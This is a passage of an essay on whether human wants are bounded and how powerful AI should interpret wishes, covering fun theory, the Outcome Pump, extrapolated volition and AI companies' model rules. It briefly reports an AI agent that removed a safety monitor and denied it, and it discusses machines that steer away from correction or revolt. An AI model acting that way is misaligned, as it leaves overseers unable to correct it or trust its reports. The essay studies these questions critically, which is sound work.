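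### Fun that grows with the mind

In *Fun Theory*, a series of essays from 2008 and 2009, the American AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky considers whether people would ever run out of fun, a question Bostrom leaves open. Yudkowsky thinks much of the enjoyment of a puzzle comes from learning something new. Noughts and crosses, for example, stops being fun once a child sees how never to lose, and playing more games won't bring the fun back. Fun could therefore run out if there were no new ideas left that the mind could grasp.

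His answer is that minds should grow. A mind of fixed size might exhaust the ideas within its reach, but each increase in intelligence would bring more within reach, and he expects the supply to grow faster than people could use it up. He cites the Busy Beaver numbers as evidence that the ideas never run out. The nth number is the greatest number of steps that a simple computing machine with n internal states can take before stopping. For two, three, four and five states, the numbers are 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. No single method can calculate them all, and any fixed set of sound axioms can prove the values of only finitely many, so mathematicians who wanted to continue would keep needing new ideas.

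Yudkowsky also thinks effort is part of the fun. He wants technology to remove dull work to make room for better work, as a good game designer removes tedious steps and keeps the hard decisions. On this view, Kurzweil's gambler needed a harder game, and would have needed another after mastering it.

Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016) acknowledge in *Artificial Fun* that an endless supply of new ideas doesn't guarantee an endless supply of enjoyable ones. They define a function that is true when a given mind would have fun with a given piece of information. The mind must be able to understand the information, and either the information must be new to it (novelty fun) or the mind must enjoy working it out (process fun). Washing the dishes provides neither kind, but a biologist who finds a new beetle by her usual method has novelty fun. Euler could have had process fun when he found a new proof that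 there are infinitely many primes, some two thousand years after Euclid's.

Taken literally, the definition counts anything new and intelligible as fun, including a stranger's phone number. It is too broad, since Ziesche and Yampolskiy accept elsewhere that many novelties are boring. Even with this definition, they say they can't prove that the total amount of fun is infinite, and they think it almost certain that not every human mind can reach an infinite part of it. They also observe that people today can reach much more of it than people thousands of years ago, which supports the expansion view for the past and near future.

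Williams's third premise also becomes relevant again if minds grow. A person who had to become a thousand times more intelligent to stay interested might end up sharing very few aims with her earlier self. Yudkowsky can reply that children's aims also change as they grow up, and nobody advises them to remain children. This is a fair answer to the charge that growth amounts to death, but a weaker one for an adult who loves her present life and wants that life to continue.

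Growth would not help much either if greater minds had always done everything first. Yudkowsky made this complaint about the Culture, the society in Iain M. Banks's novels, where machine Minds make the important decisions and people amuse themselves. He would prefer people to keep the central role in their own future.

### Pinker against Carl and Winegard

Noah Carl and Bo Winegard, the editors of the magazine Aporia, made a similar complaint in *Is progress always good?*, a reply to Pinker. Pinker had said on the podcast *Triggernometry* that he was sceptical that people need struggle to give their lives meaning, and that they could find enormous opportunities for purpose in improving human well-being around the world. Carl and Winegard argued that humans evolved in small bands whose members depended on one another, so people find meaning in being valuable to their group, and having plenty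 to consume can't replace feeling useful.

Their evidence includes experiments in which people thought less of themselves after hearing that others had chosen to exclude them from a group task, but not when a lottery had excluded them. They add that unemployment and feeling like a burden in old age are among the strongest predictors of depression, and that suicide rates typically fall in wartime. These findings make it plausible that most people want others to need them, but they are less informative about a world without work. Someone who loses a job today also loses income, and loses standing among neighbours who still work. Neither loss would happen in the same way if machines did everybody's job.

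Carl and Winegard accept that technology has often created new purposes, since nobody could be an electric guitarist or a rocket designer until the twentieth century. They expect AI to be different if it becomes better than people at most creative and intellectual work, because people would then consume a great deal and contribute little beyond typing prompts. They imagine a scientist who is deeply satisfied when he solves a problem after years of work, and they doubt he would have been better off with the answer on day one.

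A researcher who wants both to know the answer and to find it himself loses the chance to find it if he is given it on day one. How bad that is depends on the problem. An early answer about the mating calls of an obscure frog may only spoil his fun. But if he was looking for a cure for a disease that kills children, he should surely take it, and would probably think less of himself if he hesitated.

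In *Steven Pinker replies to our article on progress and meaning*, Pinker said he had never promised a world without danger, conflict or hardship, and he compared worrying about what to do in such a world to worrying about which harp music to take to heaven. He told critics concerned about boredom after all problems are solved to relax, because "Trouble will find us." Pathogens keep evolving, he argued, human nature includes destructive impulses, and policies involve trade-offs, such as that between security and individual rights. He also repeated Deutsch's motto that solutions create new problems.

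He went further on intellectual problems, saying that a world in which people had solved them all would be incoherent. However successful a theory is, one can ask why the world is as the theory describes it rather than some other way. Each answer raises a deeper question, without end.

This is a good argument that the questions never run out, but anyone can produce endless questions by repeating "why?" Pinker also needs the later questions to be worth asking and to have answers that people can find. Perhaps the chain of explanations ends in facts that have no explanation, or in answers that people could test only with a particle accelerator the size of the Milky Way. People might then still have questions but no way to answer them.

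In their comments on Pinker's reply, Carl and Winegard wrote that the thought experiment is still useful even if such a utopia is impossible. They wanted to know whether human fulfilment keeps rising as danger, conflict and hardship fall, and one can consider that without expecting any of them to reach zero. They are right about impossibility, because something impossible can still be coherent, which is why Aaronson's perpetual motion machine is easier to think about than a square circle. Incoherence would be a more serious objection, but Pinker raises it only against solving every intellectual problem. A world in which people have solved all the problems that trouble them is coherent.

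Carl and Winegard also restated their main worry in a form that doesn't assume a utopia. New technologies could surpass people in one field after another, leaving many of them without problems to work on. Pinker's point that questions are endless doesn't resolve this worry, because scientists would still have nothing to work on if a machine answered each new question before any person could. The claim that "solutions create new problems" is a reason to expect that something will always need doing, but Carl and Winegard are asking whether people will be the ones doing it.

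Pinker could make a better reply, that people can be useful even when machines are better at everything. Suppose a machine solves in an hour a problem that takes a mathematician a year. Her work is still useful if there are more problems than hours of machine time. But once an extra hour costs less than a meal, anyone who wants the answer will buy the hour. Pinker's remark about trouble holds up better in private life, where there will still be illness and grief, and a dying man may want his brother beside him, however good the robot nurses are. That leaves most people with some way to be needed, though the scientist will still have lost the problem he was working on.

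### Hobbyists and mathematicians

Some people have already had this experience. Volunteers who decompile video games reconstruct a game's readable source code from the finished program, which used to take a team years for a game of moderate size. The website decomp.dev tracked their progress. On 15 October 2026 its pseudonymous administrator, Encounter, announced that it was closing because "the community aspect of decompilation has been broken", as Koebler reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026). Recent AI models had made the work far easier. The site had turned decompilation into a kind of game, in which volunteers enjoyed watching a percentage rise when every fraction took real effort. Encounter wrote that it had become "a hollow numbers game" for people who just wanted to make the number go up. (The closure was partial. According to Kicevski (2026), in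 *decomp.dev Disables Its Public Index as AI-Assisted Ports Strain the Community*, the site withdrew its public index and stopped taking new entries, but existing projects keep their own pages.)

Koebler writes that some people decompile games to find glitches that help them finish faster, some to modify a game or run it on a new machine, some to preserve code that might be lost, and some because they like the challenge. AI can give most of them what they want sooner. The work matters more than the result only to those who like the challenge, and they can still decompile games by hand, as people still do crosswords without looking up the answers.

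The hobbyists can't so easily keep a community in which their work counts. In VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), Encounter complained mainly about people who copied unfinished projects, "finished" them with AI and gave little back, rather than about AI itself. Chess players have kept their game alive beside unbeatable computers partly because tournaments ban outside help. Open-source projects have no such defence, because they invite anyone to take the code. Better rules might therefore have saved some of what the hobbyists lost. Encounter also said that decompilation was primarily research by people who loved the games and wanted to understand how they worked. A copy finished by a machine doesn't give anyone that understanding.

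Mathematicians faced the same change on a larger scale in 2026. Howlett (2026), in *The summer AI ate math*, was already describing a profession confronting machines that surpass the most brilliant human minds. In October, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) reported grief, anger and a desperate search for fresh ideas. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced that he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Ten days later, Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, called her essay "an existential crisis of a post".

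These reactions support Carl and Winegard, since mathematics has not run out of problems and mathematicians are distressed anyway. But they come from people who chose to write or speak to reporters in the first months of a shock. Nobody yet knows how many mathematicians feel this way, or whether they will in ten years, and people often adapt to losses. Not all mathematicians are gloomy now. *A New Dawn For Mathematical Progress* (Kasirzadeh, 2026) describes AI as a transformative chapter in the story of mathematics, but not the last one.

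The proof also gives Pinker some support, because it raised a deeper question. The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer code, which a machine has checked but no human has read in full. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), an essay on what mathematicians are now for, quotes the number theorist Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". It also quotes Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, who said a month before the proof that the age of the lone hero was passing and that "some things are being lost". Tao wants his colleagues to care less about being first to prove a result and more about explaining proofs, checking them and finding the right proof to replace the first one.

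Being first to prove a theorem is a positional good, and a mathematician who wants it now competes with very fast machines. Understanding a theorem is more like running ten miles, because nobody else can do it for her, though a machine may make it easier. Tao's proposal therefore offers a lasting purpose to people who went into mathematics to understand it, but perhaps only a temporary one to those who want to be useful by explaining it, since machines may eventually write the best explanations too.

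## Telling a powerful AI what to do

If people's wants are few and fixed, they could in principle write them down once and leave a powerful machine to satisfy them. If their wants are open-ended, the list will go out of date, and people will need to be able to change their instructions. Either way, the machine has to grant wishes as people mean them. The genie discussed so far does this only because the thought experiment assumes it.

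### The mother in the burning building

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines the Outcome Pump, a mindless device that grants wishes exactly as its user enters them. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs, so if the user chooses heads and tosses a coin, the coin lands heads. The user can also set a different reset probability for each outcome. If the probability is 99 per cent for heads and 1 per cent for tails, the coin becomes 99 times as likely to land tails as heads.

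A man in a wheelchair owns one of these devices, and his mother is inside a burning building. The pump can't take instructions in English, so he uses a photograph to identify her and sets the pump to make a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body high into the air.

To see why, suppose a firefighter would normally be a hundred times as likely as an explosion to get the mother out, but would carry her 20 metres while the explosion would throw her 100. Suppose also that each extra 20 metres makes an outcome ten times as likely to survive the reset. The explosion moves her 80 metres farther, so its odds relative to the firefighter rise by a factor of 10,000, making it a hundred times as likely. This result requires no malice, because the man asked only for distance.

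He could forbid explosions, but then she might fall from an upstairs window and break her neck. Each patch records only one of his judgements, and he has a great many. He wants her alive, but also unhurt, not terrified, and still in touch with her friends. He would accept the death of the family dog as the price of saving her, but probably not the death of a neighbour. Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". He thinks all the judgements a person would make have a finite description, but a long one. A genie that shared them all would need no instructions, and its owner could simply leave it to act. (The conclusion applies only to powerful genies. A kettle shares none of our values and is safe enough, because it can do so little.)

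The man's wish is very modest, and he would be completely satisfied if his mother were safe on the pavement. So the danger of granting wishes literally doesn't depend on unbounded desire, since even people with only one wish left would need the machine to do what they meant.

### Understanding a wish and caring about it

Pinker thinks that no machine clever enough to be dangerous would make this kind of mistake. He argued in *Enlightenment Now* that intelligence includes weighing conflicting goals and working out from context what a speaker means, so engineers could hardly forget to include these abilities. In the dialogue that Walker hosted, he called it preposterous that an AI told to eliminate cancer would exterminate humanity. He also said that engineers treat most safety as part of designing a product, and that nobody hires one team to make a bicycle tyre hold air and another to stop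 it from bursting.

Pinker has turned out to be largely right about understanding. A current chatbot won't suggest explosives when asked how to get someone out of a burning building. But in a note added in May 2024, Yudkowsky objected to people citing the story as a claim that a superintelligent machine could not understand human values. He wrote that the story isn't about an AI at all, and that it concerns how complex those values are, and so how much a machine's goals would have to include. A machine might know exactly what the man meant and still pursue distance from the building, just as confidence tricksters often understand very well what their victims want without trying to provide it.

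Pinker cannot easily reject this reply, because he accepts its main premise. When Deutsch predicted that enslaved machines would revolt, Pinker answered that a system's goals are independent of its intelligence, an idea he traced to the philosopher David Hume. If so, a brilliant machine could serve people happily for ever, but it could also be indifferent to what they meant.

His better argument, the one about tyres, relies on engineers' good sense. Walker asked whether the danger comes from the least careful developers, especially when they are racing one another. Pinker replied that building a sophisticated system takes a large network of people working under ordinary institutional constraints, so a teenager in a basement is unlikely to outdo every technology company and government. That answers the worry about a lone teenager, but the companies themselves would be the ones racing. They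 also don't fully control what they build. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*), which is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of what the monitor was for.

Even a machine that grants every wish as its owner intends is safe only for the owner. Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) points out that an entirely obedient system could do enormous damage if it served Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to acquire weapons capable of killing nearly everyone.

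### Humans who serve ants

Suppose a caveman who means no harm owns a machine that does exactly what he means. He gets meat, fire and a safe cave, but no antibiotics, because he doesn't know to ask for them. If the machine only carries out his present wishes, he is limited to what he can already imagine.

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer explores this problem through imaginary memoirs of humans who serve ants, doing what the ants want as the ants themselves understand it. In the first, the humans build bridges for their colonies and spear anteaters, and they find the work deeply satisfying. Then the ants start dying in large numbers. The humans have no theory of infectious disease, because their tasks never required one, and they aren't sure whether the deaths call for a response. They continue to do their jobs well as colonies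 collapse.

The ants already wanted what medicine could give them but, like the caveman with the wounded daughter, they needed a new means of getting it. So a machine that only carries out familiar tasks would fail people even if the exhaustion view were true and their wants were fixed.

An obvious remedy is to give the humans more freedom, and Conitzer tries several ways. When the humans may do whatever brings them the satisfaction of killing anteaters, they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them next to the colonies. When they may study anything but act only by passing on information, they can tell the ants where food and predators are but can't explain a fungus. When they may act on their theories, but only in ways that ants would recognise, they lead infected ants away from the nest and let the colony die for lack of an antifungal drug. In another memoir, they may do anything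 that leaves the anthill as it is. They spread through the galaxy to protect the ants, who stay on Earth and never learn that other planets exist.

Tight restrictions rule out the drug, and loose ones permit the farms. Conitzer doesn't claim to have covered every possibility, but he thinks the difficulty is fundamental if a machine is as far above us as we are above ants.

The comparison is harsher than the caveman's story, because a caveman can learn. If a machine offers him the tablets, he can hear what they do, try them and add them to his list. Conitzer considers the possibility that people could follow a superintelligent machine's reasoning with enough effort and help, but he doubts it, since after a century physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics. This seems to overestimate how much people need to understand. Most patients don't know how an anaesthetic works,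 but they can report whether they felt the operation. If a machine can suggest things and people can change their minds, they are limited by what they can appreciate once they experience it, which is much more than they can now imagine. But some options can't be tried and then given up. A person who agrees to have their mind rebuilt may approve afterwards only because the rebuilding changed their judgment.

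### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) proposes that a powerful AI should do, roughly, what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The AI should act where these wishes agree and hold back where they conflict. For example, if Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, a helper who knows it is in box B should give him box B.

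The proposal applies the idea of informed desire to everyone at once. It would solve the ants' problem, because ants who understood fungi would want the drug. It also explains why the man in the wheelchair should not get what he typed. But it works much worse as the imagined improvements get larger.

What people would want may depend on the order in which they learn things. A young man torn between the monastery and the stage might find applause trivial after ten years as a monk, or silence unbearable after ten years as an actor. Either way, he would know more than he does now, and he would turn down the other life when he learned about it. Ten formative experiences can come in more than 3.6 million orders. Perhaps nearly all of them would lead to the same wishes, in which case the order wouldn't matter, but nobody knows how to check.

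Some wishes also rest on false beliefs. Conitzer mentions people who care about what happens to ghosts. Since ghosts don't exist, it is unclear how an AI should satisfy such a wish. A woman might keep a lamp burning in her grandfather's old room because she wants his ghost to be at peace. Her present wish doesn't determine whether she would put out the lamp or keep it burning in his memory if she stopped believing in ghosts.

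Another problem is that people may still disagree after full reflection. Ada and Bruno, who each want the last word in their quarrel, could know everything about each other and still both want it. If only one person in a million would object to a plan after full reflection, 8,000 of the world's eight billion people would object. A machine might never act if it waited for unanimity, but to act without it, the machine would need a rule about how many objectors it may override. Reflection would end quarrels that rest on mistakes, but it might intensify others as people came to see exactly what they stood to lose.

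Somebody also has to decide how long the imagined reflection lasts. After an afternoon, the caveman would ask for little more than a better cave, but after a million years he might want things that mean nothing to him now. His present self could reasonably ask why a stranger's wishes should govern his life. Letting people choose how far the reflection goes doesn't solve the problem, because the caveman and his wiser successor may choose differently, and the machine would already need a rule for which of them to consult.

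Conitzer's last memoir makes fun of trying to work out what other beings would want if they understood more. In it, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided, after some controversy, that ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that time would pass more slowly for them and they could watch other colonies develop. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question is meaningful, since ants able to understand it would be very different from ants. He argues that if the Council instead maximised pleasure minus pain, it would be following its own idea of what is good for ants.

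Whether that matters depends partly on moral realism, the view that there are facts about right and wrong. If such facts exist, a superintelligent machine might be better than we are at finding them, and people could feel more comfortable leaving decisions to it. But they might not like what it found. Conitzer imagines it concluding that humanity should gradually die out and make way for a society of lizards.

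Informed desire is still useful in cases like Fred's, where he needs one fact, every way of learning it leads to the same wish, and he can confirm the result by opening the box. But there is little reason for a machine to act without asking people when they can check a prediction about their wishes this easily, and predictions they can't check are much less trustworthy. Extrapolation therefore seems better suited to working out what to offer people than to deciding what to do to them.

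### Whether a creative machine can obey

All these proposals assume that the machine will do as it is told. Deutsch's argument about creativity implies that it might not, because a creative machine must be free to revise its own values. He gave Walker the example of a machine in 1900 that had to choose among steam engines, electrochemistry and solar power for generating more electricity. If it couldn't change the values that guided its choice, it would get stuck once it had tried everything those values allowed.

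Deutsch thinks such machines would be people, with rights, and that forcing them to compute for us would be slavery. He thinks a slave revolt is the most plausible way they could cause a disaster. His remedy is to raise them as members of society, within what the philosopher Karl Popper called traditions of criticism, which let people challenge one another's ideas without destroying their society.

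Pinker replied that a machine can have wide freedom within a task without wanting freedom in general. A machine asked to write a melody needn't want to get up and walk around, unless someone programs that drive into it. He would rather build tools than agents or rivals.

ChatGPT seems to fit Pinker's view. It writes poems when people ask for them, and he thought its poem about electrons was pretty creative. Deutsch denied that it was creative in his sense, observing that even a calculator can produce a number nobody has seen before. But he also said that he wouldn't call a machine general if it were content to serve. If disobedience is part of what he means by general intelligence, then no general intelligence can be obedient, but this is true only by definition. People may still be able to get all the cures and melodies they want from machines he wouldn't call general.

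If Deutsch is right, though, people will have to bargain with machines that have their own desires. How well people do will depend heavily on whether either side can be satisfied.

### Dividing resources

Suppose two parties must divide a fixed stock of resources, such as the energy of the Sun. They could be humans and machines, or two groups of people with very different aims. One party has bounded desires, and its satisfaction is 1 − e^(−1000x), where x is its share. The other party's wants grow in proportion to what it has, so its satisfaction equals its share.

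| Bounded party's share | Bounded party's satisfaction | Other party's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.632 | 0.999 |
| 1% | 0.99995 | 0.99 |
| 50% | almost exactly 1 | 0.50 |

If the bounded party accepts 1 per cent instead of half, its satisfaction falls by less than 0.00005, and the other party's nearly doubles. One per cent need not mean hardship, since 1 per cent of the Sun's output, divided among eight billion people, would give each of them about 25 times as much power as the whole world uses now.

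No such bargain is possible if the value each party places on its share grows in proportion to the share's size, because whatever one gains, the other loses. Such parties also have more reason to fight. Each is indifferent between half of everything and a fair coin toss for all of it. If war would do no damage, each will therefore prefer war to a treaty whenever its chance of winning everything is greater than the share on offer. The bounded party would much prefer a guaranteed 1 per cent, which it values at 0.99995, to the same coin toss, which it values at about 0.5.

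Whether the two parties' satisfactions can be compared makes little difference here. The division that gives the greatest total satisfaction leaves the bounded party with about 0.7 per cent. If its satisfaction counted a thousand times as heavily as the other party's, its share would rise only to 1.4 per cent.

Other assumptions matter more. The bargain fails if the bounded party's desires are positional, so that it minds its neighbour having 99 times as much. Both parties must also be honest about their desires, because everyone has a reason to claim to be insatiable under a rule that gives nearly everything to whoever is hardest to satisfy.

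The bounded party might also be mistaken about its future wants. Suppose it signs the treaty when it cares about only one kind of good, and inventors later bring the number to a hundred. In the earlier model of new goods, its satisfaction becomes 100(1 − e^(−10x)). One per cent then gives it 9.5 out of a possible 100, while half would have given it 99.3. A caveman who had everything he could think of might have signed away the other 99 per cent, leaving his descendants too little to satisfy wants he had not imagined. If the expansion view is even possibly right, people should be slow to make such a treaty permanent.

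### Aiming for enough

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that AI should aim for enough instead of as much as possible. They belong to the "post-growth" school, which wants rich countries to stop pursuing economic growth as a goal, and they reject the claim, common among enthusiasts for faster technology, that human wants are infinite. Their alternative, which they call satisficing, is to meet several thresholds at once without pushing any single aim to the extreme. Exceeding one threshold can't make up for falling short of another. Their model is the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", a ring whose inner edge marks the resources people need and whose outer edge marks what the planet can bear.

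O'Neill and colleagues think that an AI told to get humanity into the Doughnut is less likely to cause disaster than one told to maximise economic output. The Outcome Pump example partly supports this. If the man had asked only for his mother to be at least 20 metres from the centre, the pump would not have favoured 100 metres over 20, and the firefighter would still have been a hundred times as likely as the explosion. But she could be dead and still meet that threshold. Satisficing removes the pressure towards extremes, but it doesn't supply the values the man left out.

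Telling an AI to make sure that everyone has enough may not remove all of the pressure to acquire more. The AI can always make success a little more certain by building another reserve or disarming another possible threat. Hobbes argued that people behave similarly, seeking more power to protect what they have even when they would be content with a moderate amount. Designers would therefore also have to limit how much certainty the AI pursues.

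O'Neill and colleagues also rely on the claim that extra income does little for well-being once people's needs are met, which is hard to reconcile with the surveys by Stevenson and Wolfers and by Killingsworth. Their case is stronger if it rests on safety and the environment. They propose that communities decide democratically what counts as enough and limit their own desires. This at least gives people a say in the thresholds. But the caveman's community would have settled on meat, fire and a safe cave, so the thresholds would need regular revision, and a minority who wanted more would have to live with the majority's idea of enough.

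*Better Futures* (2025), an essay series led by the philosopher William MacAskill at the research organisation Forethought, comes close to the opposite conclusion. It argues that a future without poverty or disease could still achieve only a small part of what was possible. A civilisation that met everybody's needs and then wasted the rest of the galaxy would have lost almost everything worth having on views that make value proportional to resources, though it might have lost very little on views that treat value as bounded. The essays present bargains between people with different values as one hopeful way forward, but warn that threats could spoil these bargains and that early decisions could persist for a very long time.

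The two proposals are easier to combine than they look. Meeting everyone's thresholds might take 1 per cent of the available resources, and people could then argue about how to use the rest. But O'Neill and colleagues want caps on energy and material use, so on Earth they would leave much of the rest unused. They disagree with Forethought mostly about whether there is anything important to do after everyone has enough.

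### The rules that AI companies have written

AI companies already have to decide how their models should treat people's wishes, though these mostly concern everyday tasks such as emails and bills. OpenAI publishes its answers in its Model Spec, which it revised on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says models must understand human intentions and values well enough to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation, while staying faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

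*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that a model that follows instructions only literally fails in cases its users did not foresee. The revised Spec also warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants, or what a future society should choose, because this substitutes the model's judgement for theirs. OpenAI gives the example of a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise the point and help the user think, but a guess that the user will come to regret the email doesn't entitle it to act as if the user had chosen not to send it.

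This uses extrapolated wishes in a very limited way. The model may guess what the user would want on reflection, as Conitzer's Council does for the ants, but it must present the guess to the user, who can reject it. OpenAI is just as cautious about humanity as a whole. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) states that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, but that models are not to pursue it on their own initiative.

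Other rules concern wants that change. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German report on the revision, explains that a model should not treat a request made in one situation as a lasting preference unless the user says so. The model must distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference may never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. An agent that pays bills automatically should stop and ask if a supplier's bank details have changed. These rules are sensible for people with open-ended desires, because a machine that remembers everything could otherwise keep acting on wants its user no longer has.

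Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in difficult cases. In the angry email example, most people would be glad of the warning, and waiting until morning would do little harm. It is harder to know what a model should do for someone who has heard the same warning about a bad investment ten times and still wants to make it. On Mowshowitz's reading, the model should warn them and then let them invest.

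Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, mostly favours cultivating good values and judgement in a model over giving it clear rules. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that to cope with new situations, models need to understand why people want them to behave in certain ways. In one of the company's examples, reported by The Decoder, a model trained to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics might come to care more about ticking boxes than about helping. Some absolute prohibitions remain, including a ban on helping anyone to make biological weapons (Azar, *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, 2026).

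Anthropic wants Claude to consider the deeper aim and unstated standards behind a person's request, and to interpret it neither too literally nor too liberally. This approach is closer than OpenAI's to Yudkowsky's idea of a safe genie, which shares its owner's values. But Anthropic doesn't rely on Claude having the right values. During the current period of AI development, it ranks not undermining human oversight above ethics, because training is imperfect and a model might have bad values without anyone, including the model, noticing.

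The Outcome Pump shows why such a rule is necessary. The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and time almost always resets if the user presses it. This makes the pump favour every future in which he doesn't press it, for whatever reason. In Yudkowsky's story, a burning beam falls on the user as he reaches for the button. A means of correction is worse than useless if the machine steers away from outcomes in which someone uses it. Both companies therefore ask their models not to evade correction or shutdown. OpenAI also wants its models to make their actions easy to follow, to report signs of their own misalignment, and to treat the side effects of their actions as real even when a task looks like a test.

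These documents describe what the companies are aiming for. OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and an agent that removes its monitor and denies doing so falls short of that aim.

The companies also keep most of the power to make corrections for themselves. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, the legal scholar Yuval Shany complains that Anthropic is brief and abstract about the more specific guidelines it may give Claude, and that it is unclear where they come from or how they rank against one another. He also notes that Anthropic's own interests generally take precedence over those of users. However often users of either company's models change their wishes, they can't change the limits on what the models will grant.

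## Taking a powerful AI's advice on what to want

A model can suggest wishes as well as carry them out, within whatever limits a company sets. That would help the caveman, who can ask only for things he already knows about. But if he asks for something because the model mentioned it, the model has influenced what he wants.

In October 2025, the computer scientist David Bau posted *The Two Merchants*, a fable about two merchants selling magic lamps. One lamp holds a genie that fulfils its owner's deepest desires without being asked, working them out from how the owner spends gold, where they walk and what makes them smile. The other lamp grants nothing, but its light shows people where their choices lead and which paths they have missed, and it asks them questions. Most of the crowd wants the genie. An old woman who has had many wishes granted prefers the light, because she lacked an understanding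 of "which wishes were worth making". Years later, the genie's owners live in palaces that feel empty, with endless sweets for those who used to snack when nervous and solitude for those who avoided their neighbours. The owners of the other lamp live more simply, but with purpose.

Claude wrote the story after Bau showed it his research and writing and asked it to criticise how his field thinks about making AI do what people want. Bau drew the moral that researchers are building the first lamp even though people don't really know what they want, and that AI could help them find out.

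The story unfairly favors the second lamp over the first. The first lamp's genie misreads an anxious man, giving him sweets when he presumably wanted to feel calm. This is a reason not to infer people's desires from their habits, but it is no objection to granting the desires they really have. With the second lamp, there are far more paths than anyone could look at, so something has to determine which ones it lights, and the story assumes that the selection is good.

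### The fully informed adviser

The American philosopher Peter Railton offers a standard for good advice in *Moral Realism* (1986). He imagines a person, A, and A+, who is the same person with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited imagination, and faultless reasoning about how to achieve his ends. What is good for A is roughly what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to find himself in A's place.

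Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a tall glass of milk. He is dehydrated but can't tell, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, so he would want Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

Railton asks what A+ would want for A because the two may need different things. A+ has no use for more information, for instance, since he already has all of it, but he might well want A to seek some. Railton also holds that the adviser's verdict is not what makes water good for Lonnie. Facts about Lonnie's body and situation do that, and Lonnie-Plus only responds to them. This matters for anyone who takes advice from an AI. No AI is A+, so its recommendation is at best an estimate of what A+ would say, and the estimate can be wrong. (Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition asks a similar question about the whole of humanity.)

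Caveman-Plus would want the caveman to want an antibiotic for his daughter, just as Lonnie-Plus recommends water. Caveman-Plus may love novels, but a passion for them would be a misfortune for a man who has one book and lives where nobody else can read. He might therefore hope that the caveman never acquires it, unless the genie also offers a library and other readers. So a want that knowledge would produce meets Railton's standard only if it would suit the person's actual circumstances, which a powerful machine can change.

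### Whether the adviser can speak for anyone

Connie Rosati, another American philosopher, objected in 1995 that full information might give the adviser concerns that the person doesn't share. Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser, a fully informed version of herself, must empathise with her friends to understand how this makes them feel. If the woman has no empathy, she may not care what this kinder version of herself wants, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self would like her to.

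The pie is a poor example against Railton, because his adviser would imagine being in the woman's place and remember that she hates chocolate. The blunt friend is a better example, because the adviser's sympathies have changed along with the facts it knows. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu suggests a partial reply, counting a person's ideals among her motives. If the woman wishes she were kinder, the advice reflects something she already cares about. If she doesn't, it is hard to see why the advice should move her.

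The philosopher David Sobel called this approach "unworkable" in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994). As the writer Gwern reconstructs his argument in *Against utilitarianism*, some facts about a life can be learned only by living it, so an adviser who hasn't lived that life is missing something. An adviser who lives many lives one after another brings memories of the earlier ones to each new life, and so can't experience first love again as if for the first time. If the adviser forgets each life before starting the next, it has a separate verdict on each and no obvious way to weigh them against each other. Rosati thought that anyone able to appreciate both a life of sympathy and a life of resolute obtuseness would be too much of a chameleon to prefer either.

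For the caveman, the two lives might be hunting with his brothers and working as a librarian in a city. An adviser who has just come from the city may find the cave cold and dull. If the adviser has just come from the cave, it may find that the city is full of strangers and has nothing to hunt.

These objections don't rule out all comparisons. A reader of Gwern's post remarked that he could easily choose between a day with a good book and a day of beatings from angry baboons without living both. Gwern replies that Sobel's argument works only if the adviser must never make a mistake. That standard is too high, since Lonnie needs only an adviser who knows more about dehydration than he does. In the case of the hunter and the librarian, perhaps neither life is better for him.

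Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to *full* information, and that she might accept an adviser who knows whatever the person is capable of knowing. Shemmer (2011) reaches a similar limit in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, arguing that what a fully informed self could reasonably want me to want depends on what it could reliably convey to me. This is a sensible rule for a machine too. The machine needn't explain bacteria to the caveman, because it can convey that the tablets heal wounds, and he can watch his daughter's wound heal. But it shouldn't steer him towards a life whose appeal it couldn't convey to him at all.

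### Options that people can't value in advance

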